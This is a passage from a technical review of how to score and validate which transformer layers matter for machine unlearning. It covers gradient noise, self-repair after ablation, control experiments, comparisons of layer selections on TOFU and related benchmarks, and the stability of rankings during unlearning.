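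*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) gives an extreme example, although it concerns gradients with respect to a model's final representation, not its weights. Among several training objectives compared on BERT-base, Barlow Twins, which trains on pairs of altered inputs, had single-example gradients about 60 times as large as those for predicting whether one sentence follows another. But the Barlow Twins gradients cancelled almost completely across examples, with a ratio of mean to standard deviation of 0.000, compared with 0.616 for sentence prediction. Ranking the objectives by the size of their single-example gradients would therefore put Barlow Twins first, even though its gradients have almost no consistent direction.

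A simple remedy is to split the passages into two random halves and take the dot product of the two mean gradients for each layer. The errors in the halves are independent, so the expected value is exactly $\lVert g \rVert^2$. In the example above, this gives 0.010 for A and 0.015 for B on average, whatever the sample size. A single split can give a negative number, which indicates that the layer's signal is too weak to measure. Averaging over many splits makes the estimate steadier.

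A gradient computed over the entire forget set has no sampling error when it is used only to describe that set. Sampling error matters again if the analyst claims that the same layers would score highly on paraphrases or on other text by the same author. For masking scores, the equivalent check is to draw passages at random with replacement several hundred times, recalculate the ranking each time and count how often each layer stays in the top K.

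Measurements can vary for unexplained reasons even when the sample is unusually large. Habbati and colleagues had 5,000 images per forgotten class on CIFAR-10, but for the class "cat" the late layers' share of the forget gradient was 99.5%, 73.2% and 77.5% under the three random seeds, and they do not explain the difference. Reports of a single figure such as 92% should include the range across repeated measurements.

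### Self-repair

When an experimenter removes a layer, later layers sometimes make up for part of the loss. Masking then gives the removed layer a low score even though the intact model relies on it.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 1,209 factual prompts to measure two effects of each attention module in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. The direct effect was the module's contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, as in the logit lens. The total effect was the change in that logit when they replaced the module's output with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it would be expected to be at least as large because the replacement also disturbs later layers.

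Two responses to ablation explained the gap. In one example, when the attention module in layer 18 was ablated, the one in layer 20 contributed more. Late MLPs also normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lower it less when an attention module that supports the answer is ablated. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, so dropout cannot be the cause.

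This bias depends on depth. Suppose an attention module in layer 20 adds 3 to the logit, and later layers restore 70% of that when it is masked. A module in layer 32 adds 1, and nothing replaces it. Masking gives them scores of 0.9 and 1, so the module that contributes less ranks higher. McGrath and colleagues also found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. Masking scores could therefore look concentrated in the early layers partly because repair lowers the scores of the middle layers.

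Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads and to general text. They found self-repair in several model families, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original effect. They estimated that normalisation might account for 30% of self-repair and concluded that a single explanation was unlikely.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all. They gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons gradually from their normal value, which they label $\lambda = 1$, through a neutral midpoint at 0 to the value for the opposite answer at −1. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed a straight line:

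$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the component already opposes the main neurons in the intact model, so weakening those neurons reduces the opposition without anything having to switch on. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the results at other values well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response that was checked. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier figure of 30%, which came from whole attention heads on general text.

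Ahmad and colleagues did not test whether the straight-line rule also holds for whole layers. If it does, setting an activation to zero, to its average or to its value on another text corresponds to a different $\lambda$ in each case, and the value depends on the prompt. Zeroing could then be a mild intervention in one layer and a drastic one in another, and analysts could not tell this from the layer scores. They should therefore use at least two kinds of ablation and trust only the ranking that all of them support.

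Repair creates a second problem, because the layers that take over may have low scores. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a known mechanism in GPT-2 small. Three attention heads help the model complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing all three lowers the logit margin between the two names by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

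Gong and colleagues prove that a backup head can be impossible to detect in the intact model. They construct a backup head and an irrelevant head that have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone, so no masking or gradient score from the intact model can distinguish them. The backup head matters only after the main heads are removed.

Their solution is to remove the main components first and then measure how much each remaining component's effect grows. With layers and FIT's loss, the growth for layer $\ell$ after the removal of layer $k$ would be

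$$c_{\ell \mid k} = \left| L_{\text{mask}}^{(k,\ell)} - L_{\text{mask}}^{(k)} \right| - \left| L_{\text{mask}}^{(\ell)} - L_{\text{orig}} \right|.$$

In the earlier example of two layers that hold the same fact, both have a masking score of 0 but a growth of 4. In a 32-layer model, an analyst who already has the masking scores needs 31 more forward passes for each layer $k$, or 496 to test every pair.

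On the GPT-2 task, this approach ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. As a check, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage. The success rate fell to 40%, so the result depended on which heads they removed, not just on how much damage the removal did. Layers need the same check, because removing a cornerstone layer leaves a model that guesses at random, and we can't identify backups from growth measured in such a model.

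### Update sizes during fine-tuning

Unlearning is a form of fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes the later layers' representations most. Late layers may therefore change most after unlearning even if the model did not store the forgotten text there. Billa tested the simpler explanation that late layers just receive larger updates.

He carried out 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each run, he recorded hidden states at seven depths on 290 fixed inputs before and after training, rotated one set to match the other as closely as possible, and measured the remaining distance. He then fitted a line to the seven distances. The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs, meaning that the change increased towards the output. By a second measure of similarity, the last of the seven points accounted for 98% of the total change in GPT-2 medium and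 41% in BERT-base.

As a control, Billa equalised the updates by rescaling the change in every layer to 0.1% of the norm of that layer's weights after each optimiser update, without altering the change's direction. The table gives the slopes for ordinary next-token training.

| Model | Slope with normal updates | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 |
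| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.131 | 0.000 |

OPT and GPT-2 run the attention module and the MLP in sequence, as Llama models do. They and BERT-base kept a positive slope in 10 of 12 combinations of model and training objective. Pythia and CodeGen, which run the two modules in parallel, clearly kept it in only 2 of 8. But this contrast did not hold at a larger scale, where the equal-update slope was 0.265 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.099 for OPT-1.3B. Billa concludes that the depth pattern has several causes, whose importance depends on the model's architecture, its size and the training objective.

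The normal runs in the table also used a learning rate that was 5% lower in each layer than in the layer above. In a 24-layer model, the first layer's rate was about 31% of the last layer's. This difference cannot fully explain the positive slope, because most runs with a uniform rate had one too.

Even a positive slope under equal updates is limited evidence that late layers have a special role, because differences can build up with depth when every layer changes by the same proportion. The hidden state after layer 10, for example, reflects changes to the weights of layers 1 to 10. Billa measured representations during ordinary fine-tuning, not attribution scores or unlearning, and applied the control only to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. An engineer could easily apply the same control to unlearning by running the unlearning objective with equal relative updates and checking whether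 the same layers still change most.

### Random weights and models that never saw the text

A profile that also appears in a model with random weights comes from the architecture or the scoring method, since such a model has learned nothing. To test for this, the analyst can shuffle the entries within each weight matrix of the trained model, which preserves the matrix's size and the distribution of its values, and recompute the layer scores. The test works best for gradient norms. It is less useful for masking scores because a shuffled model already predicts at about chance level, so masking a layer changes its loss by small, mostly random amounts. The comparison should use each layer's share of the total, because the raw scores of the trained and shuffled models are on different scales.

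Habbati and colleagues ran their recovery test on an untrained network as a baseline. On CIFAR-100, the test identified 22.4% of images of the forgotten class from that network's features, compared with 25.5% after SalUn. Almost all of the apparent leftover knowledge after SalUn could therefore come from simple visual similarity between images.

A model with random weights is a weak control, because any trained model will differ from a shuffled one. A stricter control is a model that has learned the language but not the forget set. In TOFU experiments, this can be the copy fine-tuned only on the retained profiles. If the forget set produces the same pattern of layer scores in this copy, the high-scoring layers process that kind of text and need not store the particular facts. If the concentration appears only in the copy that learned the facts, it depends on that learning. The two copies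 start from different losses on the forget set, so shares are again safer than raw differences.

### The order in which to run the controls

The cheapest controls come first, and a failure at the first makes most of the others pointless.

1. Score the forget set on two separate samples of passages. If the top-K sets differ about as much as random ones, the ranking is noise and needs more data. For gradient norms, use the dot product of the two halves.
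2. Score retain text that the model learned equally well, then unrelated text. Layers that rank equally high on all three are generally important.
3. Change the scale. Repeat masking with average outputs and with fixed normalisation factors, or multiply gradient norms by weight norms. Keep only the layers that stay near the top.
4. Divide squared gradient norms by the number of weights before comparing attention modules, MLPs and embeddings. Comparisons between whole layers of equal size can skip this.
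5. Score the forget set on a model that never learned it and on one with shuffled weights. A profile that persists in either is not evidence of stored text.
6. Remove the highest-scoring layers one at a time and score the rest again, with other layers of similar effect as a comparison. Large growth in a low-scoring layer points to a backup that the original ranking missed.
7. If the claim is about which layers unlearning changes, repeat the unlearning run with equal relative updates in every layer.

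## Testing whether high-scoring layers are better layers to change

A ranking that passes all of these controls identifies layers that affect the prediction, but it doesn't show that updating those layers is the best way to make the model forget. To test that, an analyst has to run the same unlearning method on different sets of layers and compare the results.

### A fair comparison

Each run should use the same objective, the same training budget and the same number of layers. The top-scoring layers then need three rivals:

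- Random sets of layers show whether the ranking is better than no information at all.
- The bottom-scoring layers show whether a low score marks a layer that is worse to change.
- A fixed block in the middle of the model shows whether scoring every request is better than a rule of thumb.

A run that updates all layers is useful too, but it can't replace these. Updating eight layers instead of 32 may protect the model simply because less of it changes, and eight random layers might do just as well.

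Comparing the top-scoring set with one random set is not enough, because the random set could be unusually good or bad. If the ranking carried no information, the top-scoring set would beat every one of 19 random sets only 5% of the time.

Each set of layers also needs its own learning rate. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) changed 16 facts in Gemma-7B and measured accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same. At a learning rate of 0.00005, accuracy was 82% after updating selected MLPs and 9% after updating the whole model. At 0.000005, it was 98% and 99%. A comparison at the higher rate alone would have made selective updates look far better than they were.

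The test should measure forgetting, retained ability and recovery after relearning. Forgetting usually reduces retained ability, so one result for each set of layers may not show which set is better to change. For example, if changing the top-scoring layers removes 90% of the forget set and keeps 80% of the model's other abilities, while changing a random set removes 80% and keeps 90%, neither set is clearly better. Varying the strength of unlearning gives a curve for each set, so the analyst can compare forgetting at the same level of retained ability. To test relearning, the analyst fine-tunes the unlearned model on half of the forget set and tests it on the other half. If the answers for that other half return, unlearning had probably hidden them without removing them.

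### Tracing scores and editing success

The best-known evidence that high-scoring layers may not be better layers to change comes from model editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) then found, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, that a layer's tracing score barely predicted how well an edit to that layer worked.

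Causal tracing and edit success can disagree because a layer that doesn't store a fact may still be able to override it. Causal tracing tests whether restoring a layer's state brings back the right answer, while an edit succeeds if new weights in the layer produce a different answer.

Overriding an answer is not enough for unlearning, because the original fact may remain in the model. Researchers therefore couldn't rely on the finding about editing and had to test separately whether localisation helps unlearning.

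### Unlearning where the facts are known to be

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ran two such tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct, with a tenth of TOFU as the forget set. They scored value vectors, which are smaller units than layers. An MLP's output is a weighted sum

$$\sum_i m_i v_i,$$

where each value vector $v_i$ is a row of the output matrix and the coefficient $m_i$ depends on the input. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 value vectors per layer.

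In the first test, they used three published methods to rank the value vectors and applied NPO to the top 10%. One method, Activations, ranks vectors by the size of their coefficients. The other two are MemFlex and WAGLE, which they adapted to score value vectors. For comparison, they updated a random 10% and averaged the results over three draws.

They measured the trade-off in two ways. The first is the area under a curve of retention against forgetting, based on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. They drew the curve by mixing the weights of the original and unlearned models in different proportions. The second is TOFU's forget quality at the point where the model's utility has fallen to 95% of its original value. Higher is better for both measures, which for forget quality means closer to zero, since its values here are negative.

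| Vectors updated | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

The random selection did best in every column, although it only narrowly beat WAGLE in the first. This is a poor result for the three methods as tested, but it is weaker evidence against WAGLE as published, which usually worked best when it selected at least 80% of all weights.

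A localisation method could fail because it picks the wrong place or because the right place doesn't matter. Lee and colleagues separated these explanations by deciding in advance where the model would store the facts:

1. They fine-tuned a model on the retain set only, which gave them the ideal result of unlearning.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained the model on the forget set, updating only those vectors. Any knowledge of the forget set therefore had to come from changes to this target region.
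3. They unlearned the forget set twice from the same starting point, once by updating the target region and once by updating a different random 10%.

They repeated this with four objectives: NPO, WGA, DPO and RMU. WGA is gradient ascent with extra weight on tokens that the model predicts confidently. DPO trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. RMU pushes the model's hidden states on forget data towards a random vector. The table gives averages over five random seeds.

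| Model and objective | Area: target region | Area: other region | Forget quality: target region | Forget quality: other region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | −10.00 | −10.33 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | −8.56 | −9.45 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | −13.60 | −13.26 |
| Llama, RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | −13.64 | −13.75 |
| OLMo, WGA | 0.605 | 0.609 | −13.77 | −13.88 |
| OLMo, NPO | 0.639 | 0.638 | −14.33 | −14.19 |
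| OLMo, DPO | 0.568 | 0.561 | −13.52 | −13.62 |
| OLMo, RMU | 0.439 | 0.437 | −13.62 | −12.95 |

The target region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, close to the eight expected by chance. The average areas never differed by more than 0.007, and no difference was statistically significant, with all p-values above 0.3. The choice of objective mattered much more. On Llama, the area ranged from about 0.49 to 0.63 across objectives.

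None of these objectives specifies what the value vectors should change back to, so they may not have made full use of the right location. Lee and colleagues therefore tried a more direct objective on Llama, training each layer's MLP output to match that of the model from step 1. Updating the other region matched those outputs about as well as updating the target region. Lee and colleagues conclude that effective unlearning doesn't depend on one fixed set of parameters.

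The experiment used five seeds, so it could have missed a small advantage. It trained facts into a random 10% of value vectors, which is artificial, and normal training may store facts differently. The runs left out the retain loss that most practical methods include, and the study did not test relearning.

A more important limit for layer scores is that both runs changed early, middle and late layers to the same extent. Both regions were random samples from the whole model, so each contained about 1,400 value vectors in every layer of Llama. Finding the right vectors within layers brought no clear benefit, but the experiment didn't test whether finding the right layers would. A layer-level version would train the forget set into eight chosen layers, then unlearn it by updating either those eight or eight others.

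### Layers that look up facts and layers that extract them

Guo and colleagues compared parts of the model at different depths and found that the choice of part made a large difference. They start from an account of recall much like Meng and colleagues', in which early and middle MLPs look up facts about a subject and later components extract the relevant one. An output-based score can be higher for the extraction components because they act most directly on the answer.

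They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using facts about which sport an athlete plays and general facts from the CounterFact dataset. For the sports facts, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on each layer's activations to predict the athlete's sport. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in the other two models, so they took the MLPs there as the lookup layers. For CounterFact, they first found the components that write answers directly to the output, then selected the MLPs that affected the answer most through those components. This second procedure still measures an effect on the output, but only the part that passes through those components.

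Automated scoring with attribution patching gave higher scores to later MLPs than to the early lookup MLPs in all three models. Causal tracing did the same in Gemma-7B, but in Gemma-2-9B its high-scoring layers included some of the early lookup MLPs.

In one experiment, Guo and colleagues made the models forget every basketball player's sport. They trained on one prompt format and then tested the same facts with multiple-choice questions. The sets of parameters chosen by attribution patching, causal tracing, fact lookup and chance were the same size.

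| Components updated | Forget facts, original format | Forget facts, multiple choice | Other sports facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
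| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After the components chosen by attribution patching were updated, the model could no longer answer in the original format but still answered three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Updating the whole model worked far better and came fairly close to updating the lookup layers. The random row is not very informative because the model had hardly forgotten anything even in the original format. This may be because the random selections used the training settings from causal tracing. A model can also easily pass the task without forgetting individual facts by learning to avoid the word "basketball", which is always the right answer.

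A harder task was to edit the model so that it assigned a new, wrong sport to individual athletes from all three sports. Edits to the lookup layers carried over best to multiple-choice questions, with a lead of more than 40% over any other selection in how often the model gave the new answer.

On the same task, Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the original answers came back after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. But random selections and whole-model updates were competitive with the lookup layers. These results are therefore strong evidence against choosing layers by causal tracing, and much weaker evidence that editing the lookup layers is better than editing random layers or the whole model. On CounterFact, at most 7% of the answers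 returned with any selection, so the test could not distinguish between them.

Probe results from the edited models were consistent with this. After edits guided by causal tracing or attribution patching, a probe could still read the original sport from early layers almost perfectly. Edits to the lookup layers removed most of that signal. This difference is partly a result of the design, because probe accuracy had also determined which layers counted as lookup layers.

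The later study by Lee and colleagues found no benefit from knowing the location, but the two results are compatible because the study's target and comparison regions both included lookup and extraction layers in equal measure. Together, the results favour choosing layers by their role in recall rather than by how strongly they affect the output, as FIT's masking score does.

### FIT's ablation and the 25% ratio

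Xu and colleagues tested layer selection by removing it from FIT and leaving the rest of the method in place. They score forgetting by closeness to the retain model, a copy trained without the forget set:

$$\text{forget degree} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \left|\frac{F}{F_{\mathrm{ret}}} - 1\right|\right).$$

Here $F$ combines three measures of how well the unlearned model reproduces the forget set, and $F_{\mathrm{ret}}$ is the same quantity for the retain model. Retain utility uses the same formula on the retain set. A score of 1 means a perfect match. These are the results on Llama-3-8B:

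| Requests processed | Forget degree, with selection | Forget degree, without | Retain utility, with selection | Retain utility, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 120 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 180 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| 240 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 300 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The differences are several times larger than the reported uncertainty of 0.04 to 0.07. However, Xu and colleagues don't specify which layers the version without selection updated. It most likely updated all of them. If so, the ablation tests whether updating a quarter of the layers is better than updating every layer, and gives no evidence about the ranking. They report no run with eight random or eight bottom-scoring layers.

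Even as a test of sparsity, the result depends on the learning rate. Xu and colleagues give a single rate of 0.000003 for their experiments. If the ablated version updated four times as many layers at that rate, it probably changed the model more on each request. The scores fit that explanation, since a retain utility of 0.48 almost certainly means the model had lost retain data, and a forget degree of 0.40 can result from forgetting too much as well as too little. A lower learning rate might have closed much of the gap, as it did in Gemma-7B.

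The paper attributes the benefit of layer selection to less parameter drift over many requests. If drift were the main cause, the gap between results with and without selection should widen as requests accumulate, but it narrowed. Between 60 and 300 requests, the difference in forget degree fell from 0.37 to 0.33 and the difference in retain utility from 0.29 to 0.23. Most of the damage had occurred by the sixtieth request. General abilities also changed little: after 300 requests, the MMLU score was 65.6% with selection and 64.0% without.

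The evidence for the 25% ratio has a similar gap. Xu and colleagues use a ratio instead of a fixed number so that deeper models update more layers. They chose 25% by comparing ratios on Llama-3-8B, one of the models on which they then evaluated FIT, but they tested only layers selected by the ranking. Repeating the comparison with random layers would show whether the best ratio, and the performance at that ratio, depend on the ranking.

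Updating only some layers saves memory whichever layers an engineer picks. On Llama-2-7B-chat, FIT used about half as much GPU memory as gradient ascent on the whole model. Updating a random quarter of the layers would save much of the same memory.

### Changing one layer at different depths

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on depth. Its method, MUTE, is meant to make a model forget something in every language after unlearning it in only three. MUTE identifies layers where the same content produces similar activations in different languages and where activations don't cluster by language. In Llama-3.1-8B, these were layers 8–23. MUTE then updates a single layer from that range.

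The forget set was high-school chemistry, and the retain set was history and law. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu first fine-tuned the model on both in all the languages. They then applied RMU to one layer at a time, using English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives average accuracy over these three languages plus German, French, Hindi and Italian.

| Layer updated | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
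| None (before unlearning) | 74.9% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 21.9% |
| 4 | 1.1% | 44.6% |
| 9 | 1.3% | 54.7% |
| 16 | 0.0% | 57.3% |
| 30 | 74.0% | 59.1% |

The objective and the number of updated layers were the same in every row, so depth clearly mattered. Updating layer 2 did the most harm in languages missing from the unlearning data. Retained accuracy fell from 58% to 1% in German, compared with 84% to 63% in English.

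MUTE's rule for RMU selects layer 9, the earliest layer where similarity across languages reaches its peak. Layer 16 did slightly better on both measures. Since the suitable range covers half the model, "use a middle layer" would have worked about as well here. A fixed middle block is therefore a strong baseline for any ranking based on attribution scores.

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu argue that the update at layer 30 failed because earlier layers had already retrieved the knowledge. A simpler possibility is that the update was too weak to change the model's behaviour at all, since retain accuracy was identical before and after it in all seven languages. Testing a larger step at that layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

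The pattern also depends on the unlearning algorithm. The next table compares RMU with SimNPO, a version of NPO that needs no reference model, and with an adapted version of SLUG. Each cell gives average accuracy on the forget set, then on the retain set.

| Algorithm | Shallow layer (2 or 3) | Target layer | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (target layer 9) | 1.0%, 21.9% | 1.3%, 54.7% | 74.0%, 59.1% |
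| SimNPO (target layer 9) | 0.7%, 55.3% | 0.0%, 58.6% | 68.9%, 58.1% |
| SLUG (target layer 20) | 0.0%, 0.0% | 35.4%, 31.4% | 75.0%, 59.7% |

With SimNPO, the shallow layer was almost as good as the target layer. With SLUG, updating layer 9 reduced accuracy on both sets to zero, although that layer worked well with the other two algorithms. How well a layer works can therefore depend on the algorithm, but an attribution score computed before unlearning ranks the layers the same way for all of them.

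All three algorithms failed at layer 30, and this was the only result they shared. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the EAP-IG ranking by Sadhu and colleagues puts the layer 30 MLP first. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks differ and Sadhu and colleagues' method updates ten MLPs together. But they are a good reason to include late layers as a separate group in any test of such a ranking.

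The evidence from other models was weaker. In Qwen-2.5-7B, updating the target layer left 15.8% accuracy on the forget set, compared with 0.3% for a shallow layer and 33.7% for a deep one. In BLOOM-7b1, retain accuracy was between 6% and 8% at every depth, which is too low for a useful comparison. The main comparisons also measured accuracy without trying to make the model relearn the chemistry.

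### Finding where knowledge remains

Accuracy alone can't show whether an update removed knowledge or only kept it from reaching the output. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) studied models that had unlearned well-known concepts. They patched activations and restored the original weights of selected components to see what brought the knowledge back. They found that the value vectors still held the knowledge, and that fine-tuning had mainly changed the coefficients in the final layers' MLPs, which control how strongly the model uses each value vector.

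Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turn this kind of inspection into a score. They copy activations between different models on the same text, using the original model, a retain model that never saw the forget set, and the unlearned model:

1. Run the original model on a question and its correct answer, and record the log-probability of the key answer tokens, such as a name.
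2. At one layer, replace the hidden states that predict those tokens with the retain model's. The average fall in log-probability, $\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_\ell$, measures what the original model's states at that layer contain and the retain model's lack.
3. Repeat with hidden states from the unlearned model to get $\Delta^{\mathrm{unl}}_\ell$.
4. Divide the second fall by the first and limit the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the layer's erasure ratio, $r_\ell$.

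The Unlearning Depth Score is a weighted average over the layers where $\Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_\ell$ exceeds 0.05:

$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_\ell\, r_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta^{\mathrm{ret}}_\ell}.$$

Suppose the retain model's states lower the log-probability by 1 at layer 10, 3 at layer 20 and 4 at layer 30, while the unlearned model's states lower it by 0, 0 and 4. The ratios are 0, 0 and 1, and the score is 4/8, or 0.5. The model no longer gives the answer, but its states at layers 10 and 20 still contain it. The separate ratios are more informative than the score for comparing sets of layers.

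To check the scale of their score, Lee, Kim and Jo applied it to Llama models trained without part of the forget set. The 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.10 when 10% of the forget set was left out and 0.46 when 50% was left out. They then compared the score with 19 other metrics, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the TOFU benchmark. They measured how well a metric separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Their score reached 0.971, and a logit-lens metric reached 0.927.

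They also used 150 unlearned models, produced by eight methods, to test whether each metric stayed reliable after 4-bit compression and brief relearning. For each metric, they kept only models that had retained at least 80% of the original utility and that the metric classed as unlearned. The Unlearning Depth Score scored highest, at 0.932 out of 1, followed by the logit-lens metric at 0.879.

The layers this method identifies are not necessarily the ones to update. As in causal tracing, a large fall at layer 30 may reflect knowledge that an earlier layer supplied. The method also replaces states only at the positions that predict the answer. If an early MLP retrieves a fact at the subject's name, later attention modules in the original model can still read it from there, so early layers can show almost no fall even though they retrieve the fact.

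A broken model can also score well. If unlearning has scrambled the hidden states, copying them into the original model will ruin its prediction, and the ratio will be 1 whether or not the knowledge is gone. The score is meaningful only alongside a measure of retained ability. Within those limits, it works well for comparing top-scoring, random, bottom-scoring and middle layers. An analyst can measure the retain model once, then score every unlearned model against those measurements without further training. The score requires a retain model, which restricts it mostly to synthetic forget sets such as TOFU.

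## Measuring stability across unlearning steps

Unlearning changes the model, so a layer that scores high beforehand may score low afterwards. An engineer who keeps using an early ranking needs to know how long it stays valid. Comparing two lists of top layers isn't enough to tell, since the lists can differ even when the model hasn't changed.

### Why scores move

If the model gives the right token a probability of $p$, the loss on that token is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the token's logit has size $1-p$. If gradient ascent lowers $p$ from 0.99 to 0.10, the size of this gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.90, and the gradient norm of every layer can grow with it.

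This growth alone doesn't change any layer's share of the total. The gradient for each wrong token's logit equals that token's probability, and these probabilities add up to $1-p$. The whole gradient at the logits is therefore $(1-p)\,u$, where $u$ is −1 for the right token and, for each wrong token, its share of the remaining probability. For a single token, the gradient norm of layer $\ell$ is

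$$\lVert g_\ell \rVert = (1-p)\,\lVert J_\ell^{\top} u \rVert,$$

where $J_\ell$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the layer's weights. The factor $1-p$ is the same for all layers, so it cancels out of the shares. Three other changes don't cancel:

- **The balance between tokens.** Suppose one token's gradient reaches only layer 10 and another's reaches only layer 25, with equal strength per unit of error. If their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.90, layer 25 has 91% of the combined score (0.10 against 0.01). If unlearning lowers the probabilities to 0.10 and 0.70, layer 25 has only 25% (0.30 against 0.90), although each token still depends on the same layer.
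- **The direction of the error.** The model may at first confuse "Seattle" with "Tacoma" and later replace it with "the". This changes $u$, and different layers may separate "Seattle" from "the".
- **The weights.** Updates change $J_\ell$, both in the layers they modify and in layers that interact with them.

NPO behaves differently because its weight on an example shrinks as the model forgets that example. The table shows this for a one-token answer with $\beta = 1$ and an original probability of 0.99.

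| Probability of the answer | Gradient at the logit, gradient ascent | NPO weight | Gradient at the logit, NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Under NPO, the gradient grows at first and then almost vanishes, so a score based on the NPO objective would fall in every layer late in the run. A score based on the ordinary forget loss is not scaled down this way and stays large, but it may level off because the model has almost stopped changing. Stable scores late in an NPO run are therefore weak evidence of a durable pattern unless the model was still changing.

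### How an update changes its own layer's score

Suppose a method updates only layer 12 and freezes everything else. The model with layer 12 switched off is identical before and after unlearning, so the masked loss can't change. Suppose the masked loss is 4 and the original loss is 1.

FIT's formula gives layer 12 a score of 3 at the start. As unlearning raises the loss to 2.5, 4 and then 7, the score falls to 1.5 and 0 and then returns to 3. The layer could drop out of the top eight halfway through and come back later. At the start it helps the model reproduce the text, but by the end it suppresses the text, so switching it off brings part of the text back. Signed scores of +3, 0 and −3 show this reversal, but FIT takes the absolute value and gives the layer the same score at the start and end.

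If a method updates eight layers, switching off one leaves seven that have changed. The masked loss then stays constant only when all eight are off, so it is harder to predict how each score will change.

The scores of frozen layers can also change. The gradient of a weight matrix depends on the activations that enter it and the error signal from later computations. Below the lowest updated layer, the activations on a fixed text stay the same, so any change in gradient scores there must come from the error signal. Above that layer, both the activations and the error signal can change.

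### The experiment

The experiment needs a fixed set of probe passages and a series of saved models. The analyst splits the passages at random into two halves, A and B, and scores the layers on each half. Four comparisons separate the possible sources of change:

1. **Resampled data on one model.** Compare A with B on the original model. Their agreement is the noise ceiling.
2. **Different requests on one model.** Score the texts of several requests on the original model. If they agree less than the noise ceiling, the extra difference comes from the texts.
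3. **The same data on successive models.** Compare A on the original model with B on each later model, where A and B come from the same fixed set. If agreement falls below the ceiling, the model has changed in a way that affects the ranking.
4. **Equal training on unrelated text.** Apply the same objective to the same layers of a copy of the original model, but use unrelated text. Stop when the weights have moved as far as they did in the real run, then repeat the third comparison. This shows how much any training of that size disturbs the ranking.

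Using different halves in the third comparison makes it comparable to the ceiling. If the analyst scored the same passages on two similar models, both rankings would contain the same sampling errors. They could share all eight top layers even if two samples on one model shared only seven. That result would show that the ranking is stable for those passages, but not that it holds for other text of the same kind.

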